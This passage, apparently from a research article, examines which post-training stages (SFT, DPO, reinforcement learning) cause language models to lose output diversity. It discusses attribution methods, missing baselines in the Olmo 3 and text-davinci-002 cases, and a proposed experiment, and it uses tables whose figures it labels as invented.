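|---|---|---|
| DPO only (invented) | 91 | 41 |
| DPO, then RL (invented) | 85 | 41 |
| SFT, then RL (invented) | 38 | 38 |
| SFT's share of the 62-point loss | 55 | 32 |
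| DPO's share | 5 | 29 |
| RL's share | 2 | 1 |

The existing checkpoints therefore cannot show whether SFT is responsible for almost all of Think's loss or for only about half of it.

The calculation also assumes that the same stages give the same result in any order, which is doubtful for training because SFT after DPO could overwrite much of what DPO did. *OrdShap* (2025) describes an extension by Sanchez and Bergantiños for cases where the order changes the outcome. For three stages, the extension needs scores for 16 sequences, counting the base model alone, instead of 8 sets. Olmo 3 has five of the 16 sequences. Averaging over all orders also gives weight to recipes that no developer would use, such as those ending with SFT.

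A developer may instead want to know how the final model would differ without one stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect as the final model's performance minus that of a model that skipped the stage's updates but went through all the others. Olmo 3 allows this comparison only for the last stage, because measuring the effect of any other stage requires a run that omits it.

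Zhang, Du and colleagues estimate the effect of removing a training stage without retraining. They approximate how each skipped update would have carried through the later steps and add up the results. In tests on tasks such as image classification and toxicity detection, they identified stages that had introduced misleading correlations. The method would be harder to apply to diversity because it needs information from every training step, which a released checkpoint does not contain. It also relies on a first-order approximation, which is likely to be poor for a change as large as removing all of SFT.

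### Studies that start after SFT

A study without the base model cannot detect the diversity that SFT removed, which can distort its results. In Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT accounts for 58% of the diversity lost since the base model, DPO for 35% and reinforcement learning for 8%. A researcher who had only the checkpoints from SFT onwards would attribute 82% of the loss to DPO and 18% to reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3 Think, diversity was 38 after SFT, 34 after DPO and 38 after reinforcement learning, so the same researcher would conclude that the last two stages together caused no net loss.

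Kirk and colleagues compare SFT with RLHF but have no baseline from before SFT, so they cannot show which stage narrows outputs more. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) also lacks a pretrained baseline, because the three OpenAI models it compares had all been through some post-training. Each model wrote 1,458 stories, one for every combination of instructions about the narrator, the reader and the type of story. The newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, was the most repetitive and kept returning to names such as Amara and Rachel. Hamilton suspects that "overalignment" caused the repetition.

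However, the study has no base model, and OpenAI has not released the models' training data. Of the two older models, davinci-instruct-beta had only supervised instruction tuning, according to Hamilton, while text-davinci-003 also had RLHF. The analysis found no coherent topic in most of either model's stories. The clearest change, the repetition that Hamilton describes, appeared in a later model that had been further fine-tuned for conversation. That fine-tuning, its data or a different pretraining run could be responsible.

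Even a base model may not be a neutral starting point. Olmo 3's developers pretrained their base model on six trillion tokens, then trained it on another 100 billion from a separate mixture, a step called midtraining. If a midtraining mixture contains text that resembles an assistant's answers, it could narrow the model's outputs before anyone first measures them.

### One checkpoint from one run

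Developers usually release one checkpoint per stage, so the apparent loss of diversity at each stage depends partly on how long they chose to run it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, most of the 20 epochs of reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 with almost no gain in accuracy on harder problems. Stopping after 5 epochs would have made reinforcement learning look less harmful. Developers may also use one stage to compensate for the previous one, for instance by running DPO longer when SFT has left the model weak. The loss of diversity during DPO would then partly reflect a weakness in SFT.

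Each released checkpoint also comes from a single training run. Suppose that repeating a stage with a new random seed typically shifted diversity by 3 points (an invented figure). The 19-point gap between DPO's effects in Instruct and Think would be far too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain Think's changes of −4 and +4. Karouzos and colleagues note that the gain from reinforcement learning in Think appeared on most tasks. The choice of test prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but random variation in training still could, because the same checkpoint produced the answers on all fifteen tasks.

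Freezing some layers may also have distorted the comparison between stages in the summarization models of Kirk and colleagues. If it limited SFT more than PPO, the loss of output diversity under RLHF would look larger relative to SFT than in a fully trained model. Training both stages with and without frozen layers would show whether this happened.

### How RLHF got the blame for text-davinci-002

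Researchers can also blame the wrong stage because they are mistaken about how a model was trained. In 2022 a forum post by a researcher who writes as Janus, now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described repetitive replies from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Each time Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model gave nearly the same reply, that the question has no single answer. When Janus altered a sentence partway through the reply, the model usually returned to almost the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

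The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus later added a correction, citing several credible sources who had reported that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected to the label. Janus also noted that many others had made the same assumption.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) helps to explain the mistake. In it, OpenAI presents RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and says they are now the default models for customers. It mentions only in a footnote that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method". The page does not describe that method or name text-davinci-002.

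The evidence that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning is second-hand. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that OpenAI had since published a description of its models. According to the commenter, OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model answers that human raters had given 7 out of 7, and used PPO for text-davinci-003. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same account, but both sources may rely on the same OpenAI document.

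Calling the method supervised does not settle what caused the behaviour either. Jan Leike, an author of OpenAI's page, reportedly told a commenter on the update that the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, SFT may have copied narrowness that RLHF created. Keeping only top-rated answers is also a form of preference optimization, much like best-of-N sampling with human raters in place of a reward model.

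Janus mostly compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, although its actual base model was code-davinci-002, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. At least one of the odd behaviours Janus found in text-davinci-002 also occurs in davinci. Text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the narrator leaving. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that when davinci was given a similar prompt at temperature 0.3, the narrator also left in six of ten attempts.

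That post also argues that RLHF models probably did not pass the narrowness on to text-davinci-002, because text-davinci-003 did not show it when asked for a random number. But text-davinci-003 came out later, so it could not have written text-davinci-002's training data. One commenter who had used both found text-davinci-003 much narrower when writing poetry. The list of training methods and the outputs do not show which stage was responsible, and OpenAI has not released the data or the intermediate checkpoints.

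### An experiment that would separate the causes

A clean test would start from one base model and combine every method with every dataset. The datasets should share the same prompts and differ in who wrote the answers. The narrow dataset could use a single teacher model, and the broad one several teacher models and human writers. The answers should be similar in quality and length, since differences in either could also explain any narrowing.

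SFT, DPO and the reward model for PPO can all be trained on the same preference pairs, with SFT using only the preferred answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) did this for DPO and PPO, starting from the same models and cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 examples. PPO gave better models on every dataset. Repeating that comparison with diversity scores would separate the effects of the two methods from those of their data.

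The simplest version of the full experiment compares SFT with DPO, each applied directly to the base model. The invented scores below show what different explanations predict for a base model with a semantic diversity of 0.30.

| Explanation | SFT, narrow data | SFT, broad data | DPO, narrow data | DPO, broad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow data cause the loss | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| SFT causes the loss | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
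| Only SFT on narrow data causes a large loss | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The Olmo 3 lineages correspond roughly to the first two columns of scores, so they can't distinguish the first explanation from the third.

Adding reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and allowing any combination of stages in their usual order, takes 17 training runs per random seed, counting narrow and broad data separately for SFT and DPO. Five seeds take 85 runs, which is feasible for small models. These runs would also supply every set of stages that the Shapley value needs, if the order is kept fixed. The analysis should treat each training run as one observation, because testing one checkpoint on thousands of prompts does not show how much a second run would differ.

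Comparing methods also requires a common measure of how far each has moved from the base model, such as KL divergence, taken at checkpoints throughout each run. Suppose SFT ends 20 nats from the base model with 40% of its diversity gone, and DPO ends at 5 nats with 25% gone. If SFT had removed only 15% by the time it reached 5 nats, DPO removed more diversity for the same divergence, even though SFT removed more in total.

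A comparison at equal quality, such as the same accuracy or win rate, would show how much diversity each method loses for a given improvement. The two comparisons could rank the methods differently, so researchers should report both. Some combinations may never reach the required quality. For example, DPO applied directly to a base model may fail because it has to teach the model to answer questions using only preference pairs.
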